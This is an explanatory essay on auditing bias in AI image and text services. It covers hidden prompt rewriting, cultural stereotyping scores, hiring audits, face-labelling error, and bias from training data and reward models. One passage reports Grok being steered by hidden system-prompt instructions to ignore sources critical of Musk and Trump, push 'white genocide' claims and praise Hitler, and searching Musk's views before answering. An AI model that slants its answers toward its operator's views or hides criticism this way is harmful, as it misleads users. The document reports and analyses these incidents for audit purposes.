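The auditor also has to trust that the returned text is what the image model received, since another hidden step could follow the rewriting. Comparing the text with the picture is a useful check, because a koala that appears in both probably came from the text. But it would not reveal a word that the company had left out of the returned text.

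### Rewriting in 31 cultural contexts

OpenAI warned that rewriting prompts could add stereotypes as well as reduce them. Salvaggio mentions one of its examples, in which rewriting prompts about blind people added blindfolds.

The largest test of this problem is WORLDVIEW, the set of prompts used in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, by Aleksandra Urman and colleagues. The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, work, religion and politics. The baseline version of each prompt was in English and named no country. The other versions added a country and used a language spoken there, such as Italian for a living room in Italy.

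They used 15 languages in 31 combinations of language and place, which they call contexts. Switzerland, for instance, appears in German, French and Italian. The 280 baseline prompts, plus a version of each for every context, make 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts. The team sent all of them to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and saved the revised prompts.

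DALL·E 3's rewriting step made some almost comic additions. When the prompt asked for an opposition politician in Australia, it added the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. When the prompt asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, it had them run along the Nile with the pyramids behind them. Individual examples are weak evidence of a pattern, so the team developed two scores to measure it across all the prompts.

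**Markedness** measures how far naming a place moves the revised prompt away from the baseline. A language program converts each revised prompt into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

markedness = 1 − cos(baseline, context)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the calculation. If the baseline is (1, 2) and the version for a country is (2, 1), then:

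cos = (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

The markedness is 0.2. Texts with the same embedding would score 0. The score for a context is the average over its prompts.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Prompts about Finland written in Finnish had the highest markedness, up to 0.47 with DALL·E 3, and contexts in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. So when a user names no country, the rewriting produces a scene closer to an American one than to a Finnish or Egyptian one.

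A high score is not necessarily a fault, since the researchers agree that a living room in Morocco should look different from one in Ohio. The ranking also partly reflects language, because the baseline and the American and British prompts were in English, while the Finnish ones were in Finnish. GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English, and the team machine-translated these before comparing them, which may have added some distance. The team's translation can't explain the result for DALL·E 3, which returned everything in English, though the model's own translation of the user's words may have had an effect. Part of every score is random variation, since a rewriting step rarely words the same request the same way twice.

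**Flattening** is meant to detect clichés. It measures whether the rewriting uses a small set of typical words for a place whatever the prompt is about. The team took the words that the rewriting had added, removed place names and filler, and looked for words that were frequent in one context but rare in the others. Then they calculated two quantities:

- Prevalence is the share of all the different words added for a context that are distinctive of it.
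- Spread is the share of prompts to which the rewriting added at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words.

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose the rewriting adds 1,000 different words to the prompts about a country. If 180 of them are distinctive, prevalence is 180 / 1,000 = 0.18. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 252 of the 280 revised prompts, spread is 252 / 280 = 0.90. Flattening is the average of the two, (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

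Swiss and Nordic contexts had the highest scores. Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT-Image, and all three Swiss contexts scored above 0.48 in every system. Words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" turned up in nearly every Swiss prompt, whatever the subject. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

The distinctive words for other countries were also clichés. Egypt got "pyramid" and "sphinx", Mexico got "sombrero" and "mariachi", and Saudi Arabia got "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe). Some Arabic-speaking contexts had high markedness without extreme flattening, which can happen when the rewriting changes prompts a lot but uses words that suit each subject.

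The flattening ranking deserves some caution because its formula averages prevalence and spread. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average to penalize imbalance. But an ordinary average lets a high value make up for a low one. The geometric mean, which they rejected, does penalize imbalance, and would give the invented country above a score of √(0.18 × 0.90) ≈ 0.40 instead of 0.54. A country with 0.45 on both measures would rank below the invented one with the ordinary average but above it with the geometric mean.

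The Swiss contexts have this kind of imbalance, with low prevalence and very high spread, so their place at the top depends partly on the formula. Even without the formula, the spread is striking in the Swiss and Nordic contexts, where at least one of the ten typical words appeared in 77% to 96% of the revised prompts.

### Whether the added words change the pictures

A stereotyped prompt matters less if the image model would have drawn the same stereotype anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues used two open image models, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, which have no rewriting step of their own. Each model drew pictures from the original prompts and from GPT-Image's revised versions, with all other settings the same. A third model then described every picture, and the researchers calculated the two scores from these descriptions.

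The revised prompts led to more stereotyped pictures. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux. The increase was largest for the UK, at 34% with SDXL and 52% with Flux. Some words were distinctive only in descriptions of pictures made from revised prompts, such as "outback" and "kangaroo" for Australia, "cobblestone" and "pub" for the UK, and "marigold" and "taj" for India. With each model, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common with the revised prompts, and one or two became less common.

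India was a partial exception because both models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. Some of the stereotyping therefore came from the image models, and the rewriting added different clichés.

The design is convincing because the same model generates both pictures, so its own biases affect both. But the experiment covered only the US, the UK, Australia and India, which left out most of the places with the highest scores. The team restricted it to English because the language of a prompt can also change the pictures.

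A follow-up on Switzerland partly filled the gap by comparing pictures from three versions of each prompt: a direct translation into German, French or Italian, an English version with "in Switzerland" added, and GPT-Image's revision of that English version. The revision added lederhosen and fondue, while translation added mostly unrelated things, such as billboards. So the rewriting had an effect of its own for at least one non-English-speaking country.

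The open models are stand-ins for OpenAI's own image model, which might follow the added words more or less closely than they do. Some indirect evidence comes from the commercial systems, where 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures, depending on the system, had already been distinctive in the revised prompts. The rest may have come from the image models, whose biases need a separate test.

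### The word "traditional"

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, examined one stereotype in much more detail. He asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro for images of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. He judged that someone was wearing traditional dress in 28.4% of the 2,060 images, though no prompt asked for it. The figure was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa. Some of the joggers and soccer players wore clothes that would be uncomfortable to run in.

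The word "traditional" appeared in 88.46% of DALL·E 3's revised prompts about cooking, 31.5% of those about coffee and less than 1% of those about laptops. The revised prompt contained the word for 50.3% of images with traditional dress and 16.6% of other images.

Part of this gap comes from mixing the activities together, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the rewriting put people in traditional dress. Cooking scenes had both the most uses of the word "traditional" and the most traditional dress. If DALL·E 3's traditional dress were spread across the five activities as it was in the two models combined, the mix of activities alone would produce a gap of about 39% to 22%, half the real one. The word also doesn't always refer to clothes. One revised prompt described a Saudi couple in traditional attire preparing "a traditional Saudi dish".

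Gemini 3 Pro put people in traditional dress in 25.7% of images, not far below DALL·E 3's 31.1%, but its API returned no revised prompts. An auditor can't tell from the images whether Gemini has a rewriting step that adds similar words or its image model produces the costumes without them. To test the effect of DALL·E 3's rewriting properly, someone would have to take the revised prompts, delete the words that call for traditional dress, and generate the pictures again with an open model.

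### What rewriting costs the user

Rewriting can also spoil a picture in ways unrelated to stereotypes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this in an online experiment in December 2023, described in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave each participant one of 15 target pictures and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 fee. The final analysis includes 1,893 people, though The Decoder reported 1,891 in *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*.

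The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its normal prompt rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. None of the participants knew that their prompts might be rewritten. To score each attempt, the researchers generated ten images from the prompt and measured their similarity to the target with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable embeddings.

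Without the normal rewriting, DALL·E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL·E 2 users. With it, they scored only 0.0069 higher. The rewriting had therefore removed most of the newer model's advantage:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 58%

The 95% confidence interval for the 58% loss runs from 40% to 76%. When the researchers read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The hidden instruction did not stop all rewriting, so the full loss may have been higher than 58%.

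The percentage makes the effect look larger than the underlying scores do. DALL·E 3's whole advantage was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the rewriting lowered users' scores by roughly a tenth of one. The task was also unusually unfavorable to rewriting, because any detail not in the target picture counted against the user. Someone who types "a cosy cabin" with no particular cabin in mind may be glad of the extra detail.

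The task is still a useful model for auditors, because they also need the system to follow their exact words. They can use the experiment to measure the effect of rewriting without reading any revised prompts, but they need some way to turn the rewriting off or at least reduce it.

### Working back from the images

If the service returns no revised prompt and the rewriting can't be turned off, auditors have only the pictures to work from. Several methods can work back from a picture to a prompt. *PROVE* (2026) explains that these methods look for a text that would reproduce the image. This may not be the text the model received, since many different prompts can produce much the same picture.

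Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tackled a narrower problem that is closer to what an auditor needs. Their method, EmbGA, starts with the user's prompt and a set of images, and looks for whatever is in the images but not in the prompt. It works like selective breeding:

1. Generate thousands of random sequences of ten tokens.
2. Attach each sequence to the user's prompt and have CLIP score how well the combined text matches the images.
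3. Take high-scoring sequences and blend their embeddings in pairs, with some random changes.
4. Convert each result back into real tokens, and keep it if it scores higher than the more similar of its two parents.
5. Repeat many times and return the best sequence.

The auditor doesn't have to guess the hidden concept in advance or have any access to the image model beyond its pictures.

Zheng and Fang tried the method on six concepts, including a female professor, a dark-skinned doctor and Einstein in a top hat. For each concept, they had Midjourney generate 500 images from prompts that named it, then gave EmbGA the images and a plain prompt that left it out. This closely resembles hidden rewriting, except that the researchers already know the right answer.

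The results were poor. Another language model gave each recovered token 1 point if it clearly expressed the hidden concept, half a point if it hinted at it and nothing if it was unrelated. EmbGA had the best average of the seven methods tested, at only 0.088, equivalent to about one clearly relevant token in eleven. For the female professor it was 0.048. Zheng and Fang recommend treating the output as a list of candidates rather than an identification. An auditor could use it to choose what to count in the images, and would then need to test separately whether the concept appears too often.

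CLIP may also have relevant blind spots. Alsudais found that when a prompt named a country but did not mention clothes, CLIP rated images with traditional dress as a better match. If CLIP already associates traditional dress with the country, a search that depends on CLIP may gain little from adding the word "traditional", and could miss the kind of addition the auditor is looking for.

Even a perfect method would find only what is in the pictures. If every professor in them is a woman, the service may have added "female" to the prompt, or the model may have learned the association in training. The images would look the same in either case.

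### Instructions that change a chatbot's answers

A text service can use the system prompt to change its answers without altering the user's words. Grok, xAI's chatbot, provided several examples in 2025. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder confirmed this, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and said the company had removed the instruction.

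On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on X about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. As with the words on DALL·E 2's signs, nothing in the user's request could explain what had appeared in the output. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

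In early July, Grok's published prompt told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. Many people blamed that line, and xAI deleted it. But on 12 July the company blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had given Grok other instructions. These included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified these lines through experiments. An outsider who had tested only the published prompt could easily have blamed the wrong sentence.

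The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. Simon Willison looked for a hidden instruction that would explain this and found none. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its maker and searched for what the company or Musk had said so that its answers would match their views. Only xAI could check this explanation, but it is plausible, so even very specific odd behavior does not prove that there is a specific instruction behind it.

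When a company publishes its system prompt, an auditor can run a version of the WORLDVIEW experiment on text. The auditor sends the same questions through the API many times, both with the full prompt and with one sentence removed. If the answers differ more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the sentence affects that model. The app may still combine the published prompt with unpublished instructions, as Claude's app did with its rules for ending abusive conversations.

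Dated versions of a system prompt also help with monitoring. For instance, when refusals of abortion pages rose, Dai and colleagues could have tested whether a prompt change was the cause if dated versions had shown a new edit to a sentence about medical topics.

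## Measuring inherited bias and tracing it to its source

If prompt rewriting does not explain a skewed set of images, the cause may be an inherited bias, a systematic skew that a model picks up from its training data or from another model used to build or steer it. Text models have inherited biases too. Before auditors can trace a bias, they have to show that it exists, and whether they can depends on what they compare the outputs with.

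### Three standards of comparison

Auditors mostly use one of three standards:

- **Equal shares.** If the prompt leaves gender open, half the people should be women.
- **Population statistics.** The shares should match those in some real group, such as working librarians.
- **Unchanged output across a counterfactual pair.** Changing something that ought not to matter, such as a name, should make no difference.

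The standards of equal representation and of matching the real population can conflict. In 2017, 82.5% of US librarians were women, according to figures collected in *Who Is to Blame for the Bias in Visualizations, ChatGPT or DALL-E?* (Spennemann, 2025). A set of librarian portraits with equal numbers of men and women would pass the first standard and fail the second. An auditor who compares images with population statistics must also choose the population. Only 60.2% of US museum curators were women, and the shares in Australia were different.

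The wording of a prompt also affects which outputs count as biased. If someone requests a "typical" librarian a hundred times, it's arguably correct to draw a woman every time, even though 17 or 18 in a hundred real librarians are men. An auditor should therefore choose the standard for comparison before looking at the outputs, because afterward it is easy to pick the one that makes the service look worst.

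### Portraits of a competent person

For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) collected 1,344 portraits from DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, an open model from Stability AI. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and methods on record in advance. They generated half the images in early March 2025 and the other half four weeks later, to reduce the risk that a brief change in one service would distort the results.

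Every prompt began with "color portrait photograph of a". The prompts for 576 images ended with "person", "warm person" or "competent person", and those for the other 768 ended with "man" or "woman". One researcher sorted the people in the 576 images by apparent gender. A second independently sorted a fifth of them and agreed every time. Each figure in the table is the share of women in a set of 64 images.

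| Platform | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% |

Stable Diffusion's 192 images pass one standard and fail another. Taken together, they show 108 women, or 56%. A generator that drew men and women equally often would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the set passes the equal-shares standard. (The article prints 53.6% and p < 0.001 for this total, which does not fit its own counts.)

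But the set fails the counterfactual standard badly, because adding "competent", a gender-neutral word, cut the share of women from 87.5% to zero. The total looks balanced only because two prompts that favoured women offset one that excluded them, and a different mix of prompts would have changed it.

Across all three platforms, "competent" raised the share of men from 27% to 77%. The article describes men as "9.03 times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share itself rose a little less than threefold.

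Weinmann and colleagues expected the word "person" to produce mostly men, but it produced mostly women. They suggest that companies may have overcorrected an earlier bias, or that generators associate colourful portraits with women. The word "warm" made no clear difference, but it may have been a poor test of friendliness because a generator can respond to it by showing someone in a woolly hat.

The researchers compared the platforms' images for the prompts "man" and "woman". Men's faces took up 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees and men by 5.6. Earlier research links both differences to portraying women as subordinate. DALL·E 3's images showed both, although its images for "person" came closest to an even split between men and women. Stable Diffusion's showed no difference in face size, and Midjourney's showed none in head tilt.

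Women also smiled more strongly than men on the two platforms that generated smiling faces. This result is more tentative because the researchers changed their measure after seeing the images. They had planned to count smiling faces, but everyone in the DALL·E 3 portraits smiled and almost nobody in the Midjourney portraits did.

The audit's main weakness is that it used only one wording per condition. Sixty-four images are enough to show how a platform treats the phrase "competent person", but "skilled person" or "expert" might produce a different result.

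### Applications that differ only in the name

An auditor can test a text model for bias by varying only a name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager. They built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real US job adverts. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. For each profile, the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

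Only the pairs with different answers carry information, as in the sign test that compared apps with APIs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

Human employers show about the same bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

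None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these gaps remained significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training first reversed a bias in the original data and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier stage comes from the only 2023 model in the panel. Model size may also affect the gap. The smaller of two Llama models had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, while the larger had almost none. The team also accessed the models through hosting services, which do not always run exactly the model they advertise.

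Real applications contain more clues to gender and ethnicity than a name. Keita and colleagues filled in 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions each, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They varied the name, title, pronouns, memberships and adjectives, so a woman might be described as "understanding" and a man as "technical". Five models estimated a salary for every version, acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one.

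All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether acting as an ordinary or a senior recruiter. The researchers then used the same adjectives for both genders in 300 résumés. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Much of the gap therefore came from the adjectives, whose effect a names-only audit would have missed.

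The direction of gender bias also depends on what the model has to decide. Ten of the twelve newer models that Gao's team tested for gender bias favoured women for interviews, whereas all of Keita's models estimated higher pay for men. The two studies used mostly different models, but an employer who checked only for bias in interview selection could still miss a pay gap.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two other studies that suggest caution. In one, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made 36 preregistered comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. No difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The test could detect a gap of about half a percentage point in hiring decisions, so a small sample is not an obvious explanation.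 Switching between rating applicants and ranking them affected the results about as much as the applicants' apparent race or gender did.

Tonneau and colleagues, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), signalled the same demographic groups through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. Across 14.8 million prompts, the size and even the direction of the apparent bias varied with the signal. An audit that uses only names is therefore better evidence of how a model treats those names in that task than of how it treats the group.

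### Labelling generated faces

To measure gender or racial bias, an image audit needs a person or a program to classify the people shown. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* did not count people by age, gender or race, because assessing these traits "is no easy matter".

Gender is much easier to label than race if the auditor accepts only two categories, but then nobody can be labeled non-binary. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label the apparent race or ethnicity of people in 648 images from the web. Their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier agreed with them almost as well, at 0.64. Disagreement was worst among the labels White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. An auditor could at least ask the person in a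 photograph, but a generated face belongs to nobody, so its label can only describe how it looks to someone.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports much better results for software. On 1,832 generated faces, two common classifiers, FairFace and CLIP, got race right 95% to 96% of the time and gender more than 99% of the time. A third, DeepFace, got race right 88% of the time and gender 93%. But the researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the race or gender they had asked the generators for. A face generated from the word "Asian" is probably easier to classify than one generated from "a doctor", so the classifiers may be less accurate in a real audit.

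Even 95% can be too low if the group is rare. Suppose 2% of the people a service draws are Black, and a classifier that only decides "Black or not" is right 95% of the time in both directions. It will report:

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%

The service appears to draw more than three times as many Black people as it does. At a true share of 50%, the errors would cancel out. An auditor who has labelled a sample by hand can estimate the error rates and undo the distortion:

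true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected value here is (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the images being audited, and error rates can differ by group. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), software that rated attractiveness misclassified 23% of female faces and 9% of male faces.

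Software may also exaggerate a real effect. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three open image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as turning the person into a doctor. No instruction mentioned skin colour, so the results could be compared with the original photos. Two AI models classified the skin as lightened in 62% to 71% of the 5,040 results. The rate was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for White people.

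Human raters then scored 500 of the images on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone. The AI judges' averages ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, and the humans' from 3.18 to 3.22. The human raters therefore reported only about a third as much lightening as the AI judges, but they confirmed that it differed by race.

### One share, two explanations

Even perfect labels would not show where a bias came from. Suppose a rewriting step adds the word "woman" to a prompt with probability q. If it doesn't, the image model draws a woman with probability p. The share of women in the images is then:

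share = q + (1 − q)p

An auditor who finds that half the people are women can't work out both unknowns from this one number. The service may have no rewriting and a balanced model, with q = 0 and p = 0.5. Or the model may draw women only 20% of the time, with the rewriting making up the difference:

0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5

Collecting more images wouldn't help tell the two services apart, because both would keep producing 50% women. The difference would matter if a company offered the unbalanced model without the rewriting, perhaps through another product, because the share of women would fall from 50% to 20%.

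The auditor needs one more observation, and the revised prompts are the most useful. In the unbalanced case, about 375 of 1,000 revised prompts would include "woman". About 125 of the other 625 images would show women, which gives p = 125 / 625 = 0.2. Ten revised prompts would nearly always be enough to rule out the balanced case, since the chance that none of them contains "woman" is 0.625¹⁰, or less than 1%.

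If the service doesn't return revised prompts, the auditor could try to measure p directly by running the image model with prompt rewriting turned off. The signs in DALL·E 2's images showed that the service was adding words to prompts, but not how often.

The formula simplifies how real services work. The rewriting may also add "man", or clothes that the image model associates with one gender, and the image model may not follow the prompt.

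### ChatGPT's part and DALL·E 3's

Spennemann used the revised prompts to separate the two steps in a commercial service. He asked ChatGPT-4o for pictures of a "typical librarian" or "typical curator" in various kinds of library and museum. ChatGPT wrote a longer prompt for DALL·E 3, and he could read that prompt in the app. The table sorts 680 images by what ChatGPT's prompt indicated about gender.

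| ChatGPT's prompt | Images | Drawn as women |
|---|---|---|
| Specified a woman | 40 | 93% |
| Specified a man | 39 | 5% |
| Allowed either | 52 | 46% |
| Mentioned a tailored suit | 7 | 0% |
| Mentioned a blazer | 104 | 5% |
| Mentioned a cardigan or similar | 26 | 58% |
| Gave no clue | 412 | 25% |

Overall, 27.5% of the people pictured were women, although women make up roughly 70% of the two professions in the English-speaking countries Spennemann looked at. ChatGPT specified women about as often as men. When it left the gender open, DALL·E 3 drew a man in 308 of 412 cases (75%). (The article's text says 84.9%, but its table gives these counts.) Spennemann concludes that DALL·E 3 introduced most of the bias by filling in what ChatGPT had left unspecified.

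The blazer prompts explain little of the gap. If DALL·E 3 had drawn women as often for these prompts as for prompts that gave no clue, it would have drawn about 26 women for them instead of 5, raising the overall share of women to only about 31%.

It is also hard to tell whether ChatGPT or DALL·E 3 was the source of the bias. ChatGPT also put women in blazers when Spennemann asked it for women in other images, so its use of "blazer" may not have implied a man, but DALL·E 3 apparently interpreted the word that way.

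The sources of racial bias are easier to separate, because ChatGPT's prompts never mentioned race. Only seven of the 680 people did not look White. Spennemann says this reflects the profession, since about 86% of US librarians and curators are White, but a set that matched this figure would include about 95 people who were not White. The word "typical" may explain some of the difference.

The revised prompt does not fully determine the picture. DALL·E 3 drew the wrong gender in 5 of the 79 cases where ChatGPT had specified one. A follow-up, *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025), checked 710 details that ChatGPT had asked for and found 15.6% of them wrong. The error rate for age and hair was 32%. Auditors can therefore estimate from the prompts how often ChatGPT adds a word, but they still have to check the images to find out how that word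 affected the picture.

Even when ChatGPT's prompts didn't specify a gender, their descriptions of the museum, the lighting or the person's manner may have influenced which gender DALL·E 3 depicted. A proper test would give DALL·E 3 only the words "a librarian", but outsiders couldn't do this reliably because the service rewrote prompts.

### Training data and the filters applied to it

Once an auditor has traced a skew to the image model, the training data is the most likely source. Companies rarely publish theirs, so Girrbach and colleagues studied LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions. They used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in it. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and gave no clear answer for the rest.

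They then took thousands of words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the images whose captions contained it, counting only images that showed just men or just women. They compared this with the share of women in 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for the same word. They tested two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which its developers had trained on a larger collection from the same project.

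The correlation was 0.80, and a straight line through the data explained about 64% of the variation between words. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself, that share ranged from 57% to 71% in the main comparisons. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predicts "60-70% of gender bias".

The figure describes how well the data predict which words get more pictures of women, not how much of the bias in any one word comes from the data. Suppose women made up 40% of the training images for one job and 60% for another, and a model drew 10% and 90%. A straight line could fit such a pattern perfectly even though the model greatly exaggerated the difference. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not White.

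Filtering training data can add a new bias. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how this happened when OpenAI removed sexual images from its training data. To check the effect of its filters, which also removed violent images, the company trained two smaller models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

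OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

These percentages seem too small to explain the CEO pictures on their own. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of the total:

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) ≈ 0.48

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the filter removed many more images of women from the kinds of pictures relevant to CEOs or the model exaggerated a small change.

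Its remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had thinned out. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight:

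weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. This removed the bias the filter had added but, by design, left the original bias in place.

### The language model that interprets the prompt

Many newer image models contain a language model that converts the prompt into the numbers that guide the picture. This happens inside the system, so there may be no revised prompt to read. The language model has its own system prompt and its own learned associations about, for example, what a botanist looks like.

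Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared four open image models that use language models with four that use simpler text encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts and generated ten images from each. They measured skew against an equal split between groups for every trait that the prompt left open, including age and ethnicity. The systems with language models produced more skewed results on average. But the two sets of systems also differed in their image generators and training data, so this comparison can't show that the language models caused the difference.

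In a more informative experiment, the researchers removed only the system prompt. They used the language model to turn its internal representation of each prompt back into words. For neutral prompts about occupations, the resulting text often contained gendered terms with the system prompt but much less often without it, so the system prompt changed what the language model passed on.

It is less clear how much this affected the pictures. The traits in the decoded text matched those in the images 64% of the time, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that the bias travels from one to the other. But a match can also be a coincidence. If both the texts and the images were male 80% of the time and had nothing to do with each other, their genders would still match in 68% of cases:

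0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The chance level would be lower if the 64% also covers traits with more than two categories. Without knowing the chance level, the figure is weak evidence. Removing the system prompt also had little effect on how varied the pictures were, particularly with Alibaba's Qwen-Image, where the average similarity between images fell only from 0.911 to 0.908. This measure covers the whole picture, so it could hide a larger change in the people shown.

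### Reward models

Developers also use reward models, often trained on human preferences, to score outputs for quality. They can use the scores to choose training images, adjust a generator or pick the best of several pictures. A bias in the scores can therefore enter at several points.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on open image models, which generate pictures from random noise. The researchers left the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the noise to raise the score a reward model gave the picture. The prompts for this test did not mention race, so a reward model that measured only quality should not have favoured any group.

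With two popular reward models, HPS and ImageReward, software classified as White by the end more than 80% of the people who had started out Black. A third, PickScore, made pictures more sexual. In a test with prompts that stated gender, it raised the share of pictures that software flagged as unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Lighter or glossier pictures might confuse the classifiers, but the error would have to be very large to explain the 80% figure.

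The scores for pictures of people at work also tracked official US figures on how many women each occupation employs. This fails the counterfactual standard, because a picture of a female mechanic can score lower for her gender even when everything else is equally good, although the scores might look accurate by the standard of population statistics.

The test optimizes strongly for a reward model's score, and developers may optimize less strongly for theirs. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction in which a reward model shifts outputs than of how far a finished product's outputs have shifted.

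Developers of text models usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further, and the reward model can inherit that model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma and found that the two groups favoured different values. The researchers traced these differences to the original language models and still found them when they trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data.

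### Training on another model's outputs

There is much less evidence that an image generator inherits biases by training on another generator's pictures. Weinmann and colleagues expect this to happen as biased images spread online and end up in later training data, but they did not test it. Image reward models are a more concrete way for bias to pass from one generator to another. ImageReward and HPS learned from people's rankings of pictures that other generators had made. If those generators rarely drew Black doctors, the reward models had few chances to learn that people like such pictures.

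A model trained on another model's outputs doesn't always inherit its biases. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs almost never reproduced its refusals about China. A behavior presumably transfers only if it appears in the training examples. To measure inherited bias in images, researchers could train one copy of a generator on real photographs and another on a biased model's pictures with the same captions, then compare the two.

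### From open models to closed ones

Most of this evidence about where bias comes from is from open models, including the results on LAION, system prompts, and image reward models. Researchers got it by inspecting the training data, removing a system prompt, or controlling the starting noise. Only OpenAI's account of its filters and Spennemann's study of ChatGPT concern closed systems, and neither describes a current one. OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025.

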